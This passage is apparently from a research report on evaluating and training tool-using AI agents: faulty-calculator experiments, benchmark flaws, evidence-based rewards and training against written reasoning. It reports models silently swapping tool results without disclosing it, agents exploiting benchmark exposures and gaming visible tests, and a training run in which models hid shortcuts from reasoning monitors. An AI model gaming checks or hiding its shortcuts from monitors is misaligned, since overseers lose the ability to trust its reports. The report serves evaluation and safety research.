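Accuracy is a better measure here than how often agents decline to answer. When *EchoSpec* (2026) deleted the main evidence from questions given to search agents, every model tested declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often. An agent that still answers confidently may have depended on the missing evidence.

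**Reviewing calls.** Reviewers need a sample of credited calls to find checks that are too loose, and a sample of uncredited calls to find valid routes that the evaluation misses. They should label each call before seeing its automatic label. Their labels may still be unreliable, as an experiment with a faulty calculator showed.

### A calculator that was sometimes wrong

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tests whether automatic labels describe what happens in a run. The researchers gave eight models grade-school arithmetic problems and a calculator, without warning them that the calculator might be wrong. Each call had a 15% chance of returning a plausible error, such as a whole number that was off by one or two or had two digits swapped. The researchers knew both the true value and the returned value, so they could check which one the model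 used later. Each model attempted 500 problems twice.

In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and got the right final answer. One automatic detector checked whether wrong values had spread and correctly reported that the 5 had not. Another checked for a repeated calculation and correctly reported none. Neither detector showed that the model had silently replaced the tool's result.

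The table covers four of the models. The middle columns show shares of the errors whose effect the software could determine. The last column compares accuracy when the first calculator result was right with accuracy when it was wrong.

| Model | Used the wrong value | Silently replaced it | Accuracy, first result right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 57% | 95% / 88% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 85% | 89% / 76% |
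| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2% | 10% | 88% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 37% | 77% / 24% |

The rates of silent replacement are approximate. The software found only 50% to 71% of the silent replacements in the human labels, and 75% to 87% of those it flagged matched the human labels.

An evidence trace would miss silent replacement too, because a match between the answer and the evidence doesn't prove that the agent used that evidence. The detector for repeated calculations also gave credit too easily. It disagreed with a human reviewer on 14 of 81 runs, and in 12 of those it had counted behavior such as getting stuck in a loop as verification. Two people who labeled runs without seeing the automatic labels agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.29). A tester who wants people to label "verification" therefore has to define it as something visible in the record, such as a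 second source for the same value.

The researchers then tried chemistry questions, where agents had to look up the energies of molecules and couldn't work them out themselves. Agents used a wrong looked-up value in 681 of 702 cases and repeated a faulty lookup only twice in 718. They also trusted the calculator more, using 63% of its wrong results in chemistry compared with 11% in arithmetic, although the numbers and the errors differed between the tasks. The payment failure is closer to the chemistry task, because a model can't calculate whether a database is read-only. A tester who measures how often agents check tool results in easy arithmetic would overestimate how often they check them in diagnosis.

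Anyone who plants errors in tool results also has to compare runs fairly. Agents that struggle make more calls and so encounter more errors, which can make runs with errors look worse even if the errors do no harm. Comparing all of Nemotron's runs with and without errors gave a gap of about 26 points, but the gap was 8.4 points when Adeniji and colleagues compared runs by whether the first call was faulty. They also replayed every recorded tool call in 10,881 runs and got the logged results each time, which confirmed that the errors had occurred as planned.

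### Faults in the benchmark

A benchmark can pass runs that don't show the ability it is meant to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026) calls a benchmark feature that allows this an *exposure*, sorts exposures into five classes, and recommends repairs for each class.

| Class | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | The solution to a science question is in a paper that anyone can find | Remove identifying details and use answers that nobody can look up |
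| Hidden state | The agent can read the benchmark's test files | Keep grading files physically separate |
| Generation mechanism | A puzzle about causes always lists them before their effects | Hide or vary the rules that generate the cases |
| Interaction feedback | Repeated scores gradually reveal the target | Limit feedback that reveals the score |
| Evaluation pipeline | An empty submission gets full marks | Validate submissions, reset the system and try to break the grader |

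A judge model checked 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks for exposures that had affected the score. The published counts add up to 431 such runs, or 18%, but 355 of them came from two benchmarks, Frontier Science (331 of 494 runs) and AutoLab (24 of 36). The rate was about 4% in the remaining runs.

None of these figures estimates how common the problem is across agent benchmarks. Five of the sets contained only runs that someone had already found suspicious. The 494 Frontier Science runs were the successful ones from 960 attempts, so the 67% rate applies only to successful attempts. The judge probably also missed some cases. In a hand-labeled sample from Frontier Science, it caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied a published solution and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine runs.

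The effect on an individual score can be large. In five cases where scores could be compared, the score was 0.45 to 1.00 higher with the exposure than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the puzzle about causes, using the order of the list raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. A benchmark of payment failures would have a similar fault if the broken database always came last in the list of dependencies. Shuffling the list would fix that fault, but the tester should still repeat the audit after any change to the tasks, the harness or the grader, and when stronger agents become available.

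The 2025 checklist by Zhu and colleagues addresses the same issues for benchmark builders. Besides the flaws in task setup, they found that grading could give the wrong verdict in seven of ten benchmarks. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation.

The errors raised some scores and lowered others. KernelBench overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout. In OSWorld, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 points.

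CVE-Bench had a subtler flaw in its grader for one type of attack. The grader searched the database log for a particular command and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared, even if the database had never run it. This raised scores by 32.5 points. A check for E2 could have the same flaw if it searched the whole run record for "rejected", because that word may appear in the agent's own search. It has to search only what the tool returned.

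The checklist also recommends examining strange results from a trial run. If every agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if agents pass only the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

### Using the trace to train agents

Developers can also use an evidence trace in reinforcement learning, where a model in training becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The 2022 and 2023 studies of mathematics used labels for written steps, whereas an agent's reward can depend on which facts its tools returned.

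One reason to test the evaluation first is that rewarding only the answer can teach agents to stop looking for evidence. *EchoSpec* trained a small Qwen model with Search-R1, a method that rewards correct answers from a model with a search tool. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of the questions whose evidence was missing. Within 100 training steps, it declined only 3% to 14% of them. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) similarly reports "retrieval collapse" in small agents trained on outcomes alone. It adds a reward for the share of required documents found.

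Sun and colleagues offer one of the clearest comparisons. They built questions from a knowledge graph so that each came with the facts supporting its answer. An agent earned credit the first time it retrieved one of those facts:

$$r_t = \frac{\text{required facts first retrieved at step } t}{\text{all required facts}}.$$

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the same data and three different rewards. These are the results on GTSQA, averaged over three training runs.

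| Reward, in addition to correct answers and valid calls | Correct answers | Required facts retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| A judge model's score for the reasoning | 48.3% | 53.4% |
| Credit for required facts | 50.5% | 58.6% |

Giving credit for facts increased both correct answers and retrieved facts, and retrieved facts increased more. The same was true on a second test set, where correct answers rose by 2.6 points and retrieved facts by 5.4. The questions needed at most four linked facts, so the method may work less well for long investigations.

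Detailed references can be worth the effort of making them. *HaPRL* (2026) trained an agent that searches images by zooming in on parts of them. Compared with rewarding only the answer, a bonus for each new zoom improved results by 1.74 points, and a reward for covering the area with the evidence improved them by 4.63. A record of how a person had searched added another 4.41 points over the best of the less laborious references, but took 27.6 hours of human work.

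### What agents may learn instead

An agent trained on evidence coverage has an incentive to open everything. The derivation of the payment trace involved four services and one database. An agent could request every service's dependencies and log, then all five components' settings, in 13 calls. That is within the budget of 20 and would probably collect all three items of evidence, even if the agent didn't know which results mattered.

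How much of this happens depends on the details of the reward. When Sun and colleagues rewarded every retrieval of a required fact instead of only the first, the share of queries that fetched a known fact again rose from 8.6% to 29.4%, and coverage fell to 52.2%. *EG-GRPO* (2026) also rewards only the first sighting. This rule prevents repetition, but an agent can still open every file once. Sun and colleagues capped each run at 10 turns, and their agents used fewer turns as training progressed.

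Another remedy is to reward searching only when the answer earns credit, as *LexiHorizon* (2026) does. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to use tools when judging long answers, found that agents searched too much when searching was rewarded without this condition, and too little when only the outcome was rewarded. In the payment failure case, however, the condition would give run C nothing for finding all the evidence, while run B would still earn the reward for its lucky answer. A small penalty per call would discourage opening everything without erasing C's credit, but too large a penalty would also discourage checks that rule out other causes.

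Even a well-designed evidence reward may not teach an agent to interpret what it finds. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), agents rewarded during training for retrieving evidence found more of it, but their answers were about as good as before for any given amount of evidence. In *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model analyzed how faults had spread in a bank's computer system, then gave an answer that departed from its analysis in 68% of 640 runs.

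They therefore trained the model's final decision, using pairs of its own answers that began with the same analysis and reached different conclusions. They also told the model how often each warning sign appeared when nothing was wrong. The resulting system got 48.7% of the bank cases fully right, versus 18.5% for an earlier system with a larger model. Because both the training and the input changed, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

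*Proof-of-Use* tries to reward the use of evidence more directly. The agent labels a tool result as helpful or unhelpful and cites it. The training software then weakens the cited evidence and rewards the agent if it becomes less confident that the result is helpful.

An agent can also learn the checks themselves. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden ones. Giving the agents more search time did not reliably close the gap, which often grew in the worst cases. If a training set contains many read-only databases, an agent may learn to look up the read-only setting first in every incident. Its process score would rise, but it might be no better at diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

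A developer who trains on some traces should therefore test on others, with different fault types and tool names. Developers can also leave evidence out of the reward. *TRACE* (2026), which trains an agent to find the causes of changes in marketing data, rewards only the answer and records the evidence for analysis. This gives up the benefits that Sun and colleagues found, but keeps the evidence score as an independent check on the trained agent.

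### Rewarding actions, not written reasoning

Rewarding or penalizing what an agent writes about its investigation can make it less likely to disclose its shortcuts. During one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

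Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If shortcuts increased equally, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% figure counts words, so anyone monitoring only the wording would have seen a big improvement while the behavior got worse.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*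 reports that Anthropic also made this mistake, exposing the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of episodes.

These cases support basing rewards on recorded actions. A model can change how it describes an investigation without changing how it investigates, but to earn credit for E3 it has to make a call that returns the setting. The developer should repeat the tests with swapped and missing data to find out whether the trained model also uses the result. If the reward doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, the model has less reason to hide a guess, which makes the reasoning more useful to testers.
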